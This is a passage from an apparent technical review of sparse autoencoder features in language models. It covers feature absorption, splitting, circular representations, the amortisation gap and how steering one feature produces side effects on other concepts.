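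In this proof, the specific feature's decoder direction has a length greater than one. Rescaling it to unit length changes the feature's activation to √(1 + δ²). The total activation on g + s still falls, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, while the similarity between the two decoder directions rises from 0 to 0.71. Two specific features that have fully absorbed the same general concept have decoder directions with a similarity of 0.5.

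The proof also shows that reconstruction alone can't determine the direction of a concept that occurs only alongside another. Peng and colleagues give a related identity, in which subtracting a multiple of the general direction from the specific one leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the general feature's activation rises to compensate. The cosine similarity between a general feature and a specific one may therefore depend more on the sparsity penalty than on the model.

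Chanin and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific concept occurred only together with a more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general concept into the specific one. The absorption was milder when the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time. The general feature then had an activation of 1.00 when its concept occurred alone and 0.67 when both concepts were present.

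In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to most words starting with S but not to "short", which activates a more specific feature instead. The specific feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Setting this feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the S direction was removed from the feature first.

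Absorbed features can carry much of a general concept without being close to it by cosine similarity, so a researcher who lists a feature's nearest neighbours could easily miss them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and those with sparser codes.

### Concepts that form a curve

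Some concepts form a connected structure rather than a list of separate items. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in order around a circle, and does the same with the months and the years of the 20th century. They call such a representation irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together.

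A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it, but most points on it need both. A sparsity penalty instead favours a dictionary with many directions around the circle, each active on one short stretch. Features for adjacent stretches have close decoder directions. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping features with high cosine similarity and examining what each group reconstructs.

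Michaud and colleagues reproduced the effect by training autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from an artificial circle. More features gave a slightly lower loss, because each covered a shorter arc. If the directions were evenly spaced, the similarity between nearest neighbours would be 0, 0.71 and 0.97 respectively. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. The researchers worried that a dictionary could use most of its features this way. In one simulation where only the most common concept was continuous, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

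This tiling stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. The autoencoder then learned about two features per dimension, one for each sign, and adding more gave almost no benefit. Real representations seem to vary in this way too. In GPT-2, the radius of the weekday circle reflects how strongly the concept is present, so Engels and colleagues describe the shape as a cone. Few nearest-neighbour similarities in Gemma 2 2B approach 1, which is also evidence against heavy tiling. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling is common in practice.

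The weekdays are a mixed case because they are seven separate points rather than a continuum. Bussmann and Leask found features for single days and features for several days in the GPT-2 dictionary. Peng and colleagues show that a curve can also arise from separate features merely because their activations are correlated, even if their directions are not.

### How much depends on the dictionary

If close directions came only from the model, independently trained autoencoders for the same layer would contain the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximise the average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They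 counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained with different random seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. When nine seeds were used for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise. The shared fraction fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders shared more features than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared.

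By this standard, a feature's directions in two runs can be about 45 degrees apart, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.7. That is more than the 37 degrees between tea and coffee at c = 0.8, so a shared feature's angle to a neighbour isn't determined very precisely.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their theory, a model builds its activations from a fixed set of atoms, which are directions that a dictionary can't break down further without losing efficiency. A small dictionary can't hold every atom, but it should recover the most common ones. Their theorem states that a dictionary of size m recovers an atom if the atom's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms ranked below the m most common. It assumes that the autoencoder uses the right number of active features and that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, since no dictionary could separate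 two concepts that always occurred together.

The theory predicts that features of a small dictionary should persist in all larger ones. To test this, the researchers trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on the Gemini embedding model and on a Llama-based one. They counted a direction as persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary persisted, and 69% for the Llama-based model. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a conference abstract on the same theory, adds that features should match across the two embedding models and reports evidence that they do.

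These results conflict less with the seed experiments than they appear to. Paulo and Belrose measured how much of a whole dictionary would reappear, whereas the persistence test starts from a small dictionary of mostly common features. The roughly 3,000 persistent Gemini directions would be only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so a stable set of common features could exist alongside a large, unstable remainder. Embedding models also differ from the layers people usually steer, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

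The researchers use "molecule" for a direction that mixes several atoms, and suggest that molecules explain clusters of close features. On this account, San Francisco features are near Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature because they all contain an atom for the region. With a larger dictionary and less severe sparsity, the shared atom should get its own feature and the other features should move apart. The researchers checked this with features for words that begin with "a" followed by a particular second letter. The median similarity between pairs of these features was 0.144 in the 32,768-feature Gemini dictionary and 0.008 in the 131,072-feature one.

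However, the larger dictionary also had twice as many active features per text (128 instead of 64), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size. Sparsity may matter more than size. In smaller dictionaries, the feature for all words starting with "a" had split into features for "ab", "ap" and so on, but it returned in the largest ones. This splitting disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest. Other researchers try to prevent such mixing during training by penalizing overlap or building dictionaries in levels.

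### What the cause of closeness means for steering

Researchers can often narrow down why two features have close directions by checking when the two features are active and which features they resemble in a smaller dictionary.

| Likely cause | What to look for | What steering one feature should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | Often active together, but each also active alone | Change its own concept, with a separate effect available for the other |
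| Splitting | Rarely active together; both close to one feature in a smaller dictionary | Change mostly what the two have in common |
| Absorption | General feature silent where the specific one is active | Change the general concept along with the specific one |
| Tiling of a curve | Active on adjacent ranges of one quantity | Move the activation along or off the curve, changing several readings |
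| Combination | Close to several features in a smaller dictionary | Change all the parts |
| Training leftover | One of the two never active | Affect no concept that belongs to the dead feature |

Correlated concepts, such as tea and coffee, are the most promising case for steering close features separately. If some texts mention tea without coffee, the model benefits from responding to the two differently, so they should have separate effects even if their directions are close. Steering one while correcting for the other can then preserve a real difference between them.

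For split features, the same correction can remove what the researcher wanted. One unit of steering along the green tea direction adds 0.89 units of tea and 0.45 of the green variety. The dual direction, which also leaves the dot product with black tea unchanged, adds only 0.50 units of tea, adds 1.24 of the green variety, and subtracts 0.99 of the black variety. Most of the push now goes into the difference between the two kinds of tea. If the model uses that difference, this may be what the researcher needs. If the autoencoder divided one concept arbitrarily, the difference has no separate effect, and the correction mostly adds a large push with little meaning.

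Absorption makes suppression unreliable. On the word "short", the "starts with S" feature already has zero activation, so setting it to zero changes nothing, and the model can still name the first letter. To remove the general concept, a researcher would have to suppress every feature that has absorbed part of it, or work with the concept's direction instead of a single feature.

When features lie on a curve, it may be impossible to steer them fully independently. Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles of days and months for calendar arithmetic. If the directions for the seven days lie in a three-dimensional cone, at most three of them are linearly independent. A researcher then cannot raise Monday while holding the readings of the other six days fixed, whatever dictionary they use.

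Training several dictionaries with different numbers of active features helps to tell these cases apart, because a similarity that comes from the sparsity penalty should shrink when the penalty is weaker. Agreement between random seeds is not enough, because absorption and combination follow from the penalty, and independent runs with the same penalty can produce the same artificial pair.

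## How an encoder tells close features apart

A sparse autoencoder can often detect which of two close features is present even though their decoder directions overlap. If the decoder directions for tea and coffee have a cosine similarity of 0.8, an encoder that reused the tea decoder direction would activate the tea feature on every text about coffee. Training can avoid this by turning the tea encoder direction away from coffee, towards the dual direction.

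### The measured gap

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* measures how far a feature's encoder and decoder directions move apart during training. One of its autoencoders has 9,216 features, 64 of them active at a time, and was trained on embeddings of about 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each feature's two directions started parallel. After training, their average cosine similarity was 0.57, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees.

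If every encoder direction were an exact dual, this similarity would equal √(1 − R²), where R² is again the share of the decoder direction's squared length that the neighbours can reproduce. A similarity of 0.57 would mean an R² of about 0.68. A single neighbour whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the feature's would produce that R², and so could several less similar neighbours together.

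However, features with a closer nearest neighbour had only slightly lower encoder–decoder similarity. One likely reason is that closeness to the nearest neighbour poorly predicts a feature's combined overlap with all its neighbours. Another is that the most accurate reading direction also tilts away from directions in which the unexplained remainder $e$ varies a lot, whether or not a neighbour lies there. A wide angle between $w_i$ and $d_i$ is therefore weak evidence that a feature has close neighbours.

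### Which overlaps matter

An encoder faces two kinds of interference from a neighbouring feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes alternating interference, in which only one of two overlapping features is present but the other also appears to be, and simultaneous interference, in which both are present and their contributions add up. Small trained networks tend to tolerate alternating interference and avoid simultaneous interference.

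A threshold that only switches features on or off can't correct the value of an active feature. Two units of coffee alone give a plain dot product of 1.6 with the tea direction, and a threshold of 2 removes this false reading. If the activation also contains three units of tea, the dot product is 4.6. The tea feature is rightly active, but its value is still 1.6 too high.

Costa and Tolooshams propose a measure, effective interference, that counts only the simultaneous kind:

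$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = c_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those tokens. Some invented numbers show how it differs from cosine similarity:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Tokens with both active | Average product | Effective interference |
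|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tea and black tea | 0.8 | none | – | 0 |
| Tea and milk | 0.3 | 2% | 50 | 0.3 |
| Tea and porcelain | 0.3 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3 |

The closest pair scores zero because its features never co-activate. The other two pairs have scores equal to each other, although one pair co-activates often but weakly and the other rarely but strongly. Costa and Tolooshams therefore recommend looking at the three factors as well as their product.

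The measure comes from expanding the squared length of the reconstruction, which they call its energy. Leaving out the constant vector $b_{dec}$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[z_i^2] + 2\sum_{i<j} I_{ij}$$

The first sum is what the features would contribute if all their directions were perpendicular, and the second is what the overlaps add or take away. A positive $I_{ij}$ is called constructive because the two contributions reinforce each other, and a negative one is called destructive because they cancel. A constructive pair can still make the reconstruction better or worse.

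The main limitation for steering is that effective interference is averaged over ordinary text. Adding the green tea feature to the activation on a text about black tea creates a combination that counted as zero in the average because it never occurred. Low effective interference therefore doesn't predict that steering one feature will leave the other unchanged. The measure also excludes alternating interference, so it doesn't show whether the green tea feature stays inactive when only black tea is present.

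### Four ways to accommodate overlap

An active feature's encoder score should equal the amount of the feature in the activation. Writing the activation as the active features plus the remainder e turns this into a balance:

$$z_i = (w_i \cdot d_i) z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot d_j) z_j + b_i + w_i \cdot e$$

If the encoder responds fully to its own feature, so that $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$, then the contributions from the neighbours, the bias and the remainder must add up to zero. Costa and Tolooshams start with a tied encoder ($w_i = d_i$) that has no bias, then relax one restriction at a time to see which term brings the sum to zero. They also assume that the code is close to the best one for the set of active features. The remainder is then perpendicular to every active decoder direction, so with a tied encoder it contributes nothing to the sum.

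**Perpendicular directions.** The restricted encoder can balance the equation in general only if features that co-activate have perpendicular directions. Training does push them that way. For two active features, a small training step of size η changes their cosine similarity by about

$$-2\eta\, c\, \lVert z_i d_i - z_j d_j \rVert^2$$

This pushes c towards zero whether it is positive or negative, but only on tokens where both features are active. Pairs that often co-activate should therefore become nearly perpendicular, while pairs that rarely do, such as green tea and black tea, can stay close.

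A negative bias can subtract the neighbours' average contribution. If tea texts contain two units of coffee on average, the tea encoder needs a bias of −0.8 × 2 = −1.6. This correction is right on average but wrong for any text whose amount of coffee differs from the average.

The encoder can instead keep the decoder's direction but shrink its length to g, the **gain**, which scales down the whole score. For three units of tea and two of coffee, a gain of 3/4.6, or about 0.65, reduces the reading from 4.6 to 3. This correction is also right only for the typical mixture.

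**Untied directions.** If the encoder direction isn't tied to the decoder direction, training can move it toward the dual direction, which gives the correct reading for any amount of coffee.

The table shows the tea encoder's scores on activations with three units of tea and different amounts of coffee. The last column gives the change in the score when a researcher steers coffee with α = 5.

| Tea encoder | No coffee | 2 units | 4 units | After steering coffee |
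|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, no correction | 3 | 4.6 | 6.2 | +4 |
| Tied, perpendicular decoder directions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tied, with bias | 1.4 | 3 | 4.6 | +4 |
| Tied, with gain | 2.0 | 3 | 4.0 | +2.6 |
| Untied, exact dual | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A bias makes the encoder accurate on typical text but no less sensitive to steering. It lowers the score by a fixed amount, while the change in score from steering along $d_j$ depends only on $w_i \cdot d_j$. So two encoders can give similar codes for ordinary activations and very different ones after the same steering. Practical encoders can combine all four adjustments, so you can't tell from the code alone which of them is responsible for a correct reading.

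### What happens in training

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, where activations have 768 entries. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features, with about 40 active per token, using four kinds of autoencoder: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which trains a series of nested dictionaries). For each kind, they compared the tied encoder with versions that added a bias, a gain or both, and with an untied encoder.

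With restricted encoders, the average squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Features became less perpendicular overall, but the pairs that mattered for reconstruction moved apart. In the tied version without bias, strongly co-activating pairs ended with cosine similarities near or somewhat below zero. This agrees with the prediction that training separates only features that are active together.

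When an encoder could use a bias or a gain, some strongly co-active pairs kept positive overlaps. The learned values were close to those the balance predicts. For the bias, the average mismatch was 0.04 to 0.05 in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders and 0.11 to 0.14 in the other two kinds, where the assumption that the code is nearly optimal was less accurate.

The untied encoders are the most relevant here because published dictionaries usually have them. Their strongly co-active feature pairs tended to have decoder directions with positive overlap, but the cross-readings $w_i \cdot d_j$ stayed close to zero, so adding one feature barely changed the encoder's score for the other. Costa and Tolooshams don't claim that the encoder directions are exact duals for every set of active features, and the distributions they report couldn't show that.

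In the untied versions, constructive and destructive interference from these overlaps together amounted to about 40 to 50% of the reconstruction's energy. The two partly cancelled, leaving a net contribution of about 15 to 25%. Public dictionaries for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, which others trained with a different recipe, showed the same pattern and generally had more interference. So training doesn't minimise overlap between features that are active together, at least when the encoder can compensate for it.

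Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to which kind of compensation an encoder uses, and only the table of cross-readings, $W^\top D$, shows the difference. The tied TopK autoencoder left 11.8% of the variance unexplained. Adding a bias reduced this to 8.6%, and untying the encoder instead reduced it to 8.3%. The bias alone achieved about nine tenths of the improvement from untying, although it provides no protection against the effect of steering a neighbour.

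A cross-reading of zero describes only the autoencoder. Costa and Tolooshams warn that effective interference does not measure how interpretable features are or what they cause, and does not by itself show anything about downstream behaviour. The language model never uses the autoencoder's encoder, and its later layers may still read coffee along a direction that overlaps with tea. Most of these experiments used a single random seed, although the training curves for overlap and interference averaged three.

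### A shared encoder is an approximation

For a given dictionary, the best code for an activation is the one with the best trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Finding it takes a separate optimisation for each activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats the encoder as a fast approximation to this search, with an amortisation gap between the encoder's code and the best one. The gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

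O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard encoder, which applies one linear step followed by a nonlinearity, can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features are active at once. This holds even where a slower method could recover them all.

In the earlier example, tea, coffee and cocoa lie in one plane, so no direction that responds to tea gives 0 on both of the others. For tea, the encoder would therefore need one direction for texts with coffee and another for texts with cocoa. A search for the best code can take into account which features are present, and so can matching-pursuit encoders, which choose features one after another.

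The theorem concerns all possible sparse codes. An encoder may still do well on the codes that actually occur, so the size of the gap has to be measured. O'Neill and colleagues first measured it on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. All the encoders had access to the true dictionary. Activations from an encoder with a hidden layer correlated nearly 10% better with the true ones than the standard encoder's did. Optimising the code separately for each input, starting from the standard encoder's output, did best.

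O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on layer 9 of GPT-2. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 features from each, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the descriptions to predict where the features would be active. The median score was 0.83 out of 1 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the standard one. The dictionary with separately optimised codes also scored about 0.6, which they attribute to poor training. A code that is better by the mathematical criterion is therefore not necessarily more interpretable. Their artificial features were uncorrelated, so the experiments don't show how much of the gap comes from related features such as tea and coffee.

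A standard encoder's errors also grow with the size of the activation. If the green tea encoder gives 0.1 for each unit of black tea and has a threshold of 1, it outputs zero at five units of black tea but wrongly activates at 20. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) argues that this sensitivity to size is a mistake for most current models, because their layers rescale each activation before using it. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their sizes.

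Naihin and Stambler replaced the standard score with the cosine similarity between the activation and the encoder direction, multiplied by the activation's length raised to a learned power. A power of 1 gives the standard score, and a power of 0 ignores length. The learned power was about 0.26. On eight classification tasks, the accuracy of the best single feature rose from 67% to 81% with no loss in reconstruction, although the standard encoder remained better at detecting sentiment. They did not test steering, but their argument implies that researchers who check it with a standard encoder can miss a side effect. A push that lengthens an activation shrinks the model's other readings, as in the earlier Qwen example, but the standard encoder's scores for features perpendicular to the push stay the same.

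### Reading the code after steering

Researchers often check an intervention by passing the steered activation back through the encoder to see which features changed. But the encoder was trained on ordinary activations, and steering can produce very different ones, where even small cross-readings matter. A push of 1,000 along one decoder direction, as in the Qwen example, raises another feature's score by 10 if the cross-reading is just 0.01. In a TopK autoencoder, the steered feature can also enter the top k and switch off the weakest active feature, even if their directions are very different. This changes the code but doesn't necessarily mean the features interfere in the model.

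*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strong edits to one feature of a text embedding also activated correlated features that the researchers hadn't meant to change. For each edit, they set the feature to a chosen value, decoded the result and encoded it again. They suspected that the strong edits moved the embeddings outside the range the autoencoder had learned.

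They then tried to correct this by adjusting the whole code so that decoding and re-encoding it would give the intended code. Ten steps of this search reduced the mismatch for turning on an inactive feature, but not for turning off an active one. Even a successful search corrects only the encoder's readings. If the encoder and the model's later layers read the features along different directions, the adjusted push may increase interference in the model, just as a dual correction can.

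### Correct directions that never activate

A feature's decoder direction can match a known concept almost perfectly even if its encoder never responds to that concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this in an artificial network, where the true directions are known. The network compressed 32 input variables into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained two 128-feature TopK autoencoders on the network's activations, a good one with four active features and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each of the 22 variables, Bal found the decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity to the variable's true direction, and counted the variable as recovered if the similarity was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each variable alone on 500 inputs and recorded whether the matching feature became active.

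In a first run, 17 of the 22 matching features in the poor autoencoder never became active. This is the source of the paper's headline figure of 77%, but only one of the 17 had reached the 0.90 threshold. In a more carefully controlled second run, the matching feature was silent for two of 22 recovered variables in the good autoencoder and three of 18 in the poor one. The two silent features in the good autoencoder matched their variables with a cosine similarity above 0.999.

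All five cases in the second run involved opposite directions rather than close ones. In each, the network had stored two variables along one axis with opposite signs, and the autoencoder had learned a single feature for the axis. Since a feature's activation can't be negative, the encoder responded to only one of the variables. The decoder direction still worked for steering. When Bal pushed along it with a negative sign, the output for the missing variable rose 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average.

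Such a feature can't be used to detect the second variable or to suppress it by clamping, although projecting out the direction would remove the variable. A researcher can easily find these cases by encoding some texts that contain the concept and checking whether the feature is ever active. The same check would also reveal absorption, where a more specific feature is active in place of the general one. Absorption is the more likely cause of an inactive feature when the features are close.

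Bal also examined a public GPT-2 dictionary. For each of 83 concepts, he used eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and estimated the concept's direction from the difference between the average activations. He lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5, but only seven concepts had a feature that met it, and one of those seven features never became active. These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is in real dictionaries. Bal also found that one feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A researcher who picked features by cosine similarity alone would steer all eight with the same direction.

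## Experiments on steering one concept without changing others

Even when an encoder distinguishes tea from coffee perfectly, later layers can respond to steering toward tea as if it were partly steering toward coffee. Detecting this requires steering the model and measuring several concepts, but most steering experiments measure only the intended one. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, steered features for four known concepts and measured the effect on all four. Steering a feature that detected only one concept often changed several.

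### Sentences with known concepts

The researchers generated sentences by making random choices in a grammar, so they knew each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. The grammar also let them control how often two concepts occurred together. In some training sets, for example, most science sentences were positive. The test sentences had no such correlation.

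They trained autoencoders on the activations that these sentences produced in two models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. The steering tests used three kinds of autoencoder: ReLU, TopK with 128 active features, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between two sentences' activations. The first two used activations from the model's middle layer, and the third used activations from its final layer.

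Before steering anything, the researchers tested how well the features detected the concepts. One of their measures, disentanglement, is high if a feature helps to predict only one concept:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of feature i's predictive importance that belongs to concept j, and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. A feature that helps predict only tense scores 1, and one that helps predict all four concepts equally scores 0.

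Disentanglement was high for every kind of autoencoder, and simple classifiers could recover all four concepts from the code almost perfectly. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them before its performance levelled off. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might change its own concept too little, but they did not expect it to change other concepts much.

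### Measuring side effects

For each value of a concept, such as past tense, the researchers steered the feature whose activation correlated most strongly with that value. They clamped the feature to five times its highest activation on the training sentences and left the remainder e unchanged. They used probes on the model's final layer to estimate the probability p of each value. They measured changes in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because effects are more likely to add up on this scale when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

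Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value j when they steer the feature for value i. The selectivity of feature i and the independence of value i are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|} \qquad\qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|}$$

Both sums run over the values of the other concepts. If i is past tense, they leave out present tense, which has to become less likely when past tense becomes more likely. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own value with its effects on the values of the other concepts. Independence compares the effect of a value's own feature on that value with the effects of the other concepts' features on it.

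A selectivity of 0.25 means that the effect on the target is a quarter of the summed effects on the values of other concepts. Because the sum has many terms, the average side effect can still be smaller than the effect on the target. If all eleven values count, the sum for a tense feature includes nine of them, and at 0.25 the average one changes 0.44 times as much as the target. A feature that changed every value equally would score 0.11. Selectivity has no upper limit, since the denominator would be zero for a feature with no side effects.

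The sum also counts some side effects twice. Suppose steering positive sentiment raises its log-odds by 1, shifts the tense towards the past by the same amount, and has no other effects. The log-odds of past tense rise by 1 and those of present tense fall by 1, so the selectivity is 0.5 rather than 1.

Selectivity also compares log-odds from different probes, so a change of 1 may be a large shift for one concept and a small one for another. Independence avoids this by using the same probe in the numerator and denominator. However, it compares pushes along different features, and five times the maximum may be a much longer push for one than for another.

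### Selective detection, unselective steering

Steering generally made the intended value more likely, but it also changed many unrelated values. The table gives the mean score for each condition, with the best single score in parentheses. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the training sentences.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia 70M: selectivity | Pythia 70M: independence | Gemma 2 2B: selectivity | Gemma 2 2B: independence |
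|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.76 (1.25) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.72 (1.21) |

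Mean selectivity was below 0.4 in seven of the twelve conditions, including all four with a ReLU autoencoder. The best features scored much higher, so selective steering is possible for some concepts. A stronger correlation in the training sentences had no consistent effect. With TopK autoencoders, it lowered selectivity in Pythia 70M and raised it in Gemma 2 2B.

Roughly half of the features in this experiment's ReLU autoencoders were active at a time, an unusually high share compared with less than 0.5% in public dictionaries for the same two models. The TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had 0.6% of its features active, which is much closer to what researchers normally use, and its mean selectivity scores were 0.45 and 0.67.

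A feature can detect one concept but change several when steered, because detection depends on its encoder direction and steering on its decoder direction $d_i$. The training objective of an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't penalize unwanted effects of $d_i$ on the model's later layers. Mueller and colleagues didn't measure how later layers respond to these directions, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

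Some of the side effects may also come from the steering strength. Steering with a feature at five times its highest observed activation can take the model well outside its normal range, and the selectivity scores cover only this strength. Practical steering would normally use the lowest strength that produces the desired change, which might be more selective.

### What additive effects can show

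Mueller and colleagues also tested whether steered features interact. They call two features disjoint if steering both at once has the same effect as adding up their separate effects:

$$\Delta_i(\text{both}) = \Delta_i(\text{first alone}) + \Delta_i(\text{second alone})$$

They tried five strengths, from 0.1 to 5 times each feature's maximum, and measured the effect on the science domain and on positive sentiment. The separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every condition. These results strongly support their conclusion that interactions don't explain the poor selectivity. They also conclude that most pairs of features operate in disjoint subspaces, but additive effects can't establish that.

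To see why, let L(x) be the log-odds of some value as a function of the activation. Steering both features adds $a\,d_i + b\,d_j$, where a and b are the sizes of the two pushes. Up to second order, the change in L is

$$a\,\nabla L \cdot d_i + b\,\nabla L \cdot d_j + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2\, d_i^\top H d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2\, d_j^\top H d_j + ab\, d_i^\top H d_j$$

The gradient ∇L gives the slope of L in each direction, and the matrix H gives its curvature. Each of the first four terms involves only one of the pushes, so it also appears when the researcher steers that feature alone. Only the last term can make the joint effect differ from the sum of the separate effects. If L is nearly linear over the range of the pushes, H is close to zero and the effects add up, regardless of the angle between the two directions.

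For example, the tea and coffee directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Suppose a later layer measures coffee by projecting onto $d_2$. Five units of tea raise the measurement by 4, five units of coffee raise it by 5, and both together raise it by 9. The effects are exactly additive, although tea changes the coffee measurement almost as much as coffee does. Even steering twice along the same direction would pass this additivity test. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) explains side effects with the same linear approximation, in which a later feature changes if its gradient has a component along the steered direction.

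For the sparse shift autoencoders, the result may follow from the set-up alone. The experiments steer the model's final layer and apply the probes to that same layer. If steering and probing use the same activation, the model does no computation between them, and a linear probe's scores are additive by definition.

A high R² also doesn't rule out modest interactions, because the strongest steering accounts for most of the variation. If the effects grew in proportion to steering strength but the joint effect were always 10% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, R² over the five strengths would still be about 0.98.

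Near-additivity still lets a researcher measure each feature's side effects separately and then look for a combination of pushes in which the unwanted changes cancel. Whether such a combination exists depends on how different the features' effects are, which the additivity test doesn't measure.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

Researchers usually choose a feature to steer by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this method often selects the wrong feature. They distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the input text, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes.

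Both of their scores start from a list of 20 tokens for each feature. To make the list, they apply the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, directly to the feature's decoder direction, and keep the tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures whether steering makes the listed tokens more likely. The researchers steer the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked token from the list. They then compute

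$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right) \times \text{probability}$$

and subtract the value of P without steering.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. For example, one layer 8 feature detected the word "primary" with an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

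Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. They may still be useful for steering, because both scores depend on a short list of tokens. A feature that made a text more formal by slightly changing many different words could score low and still work well.

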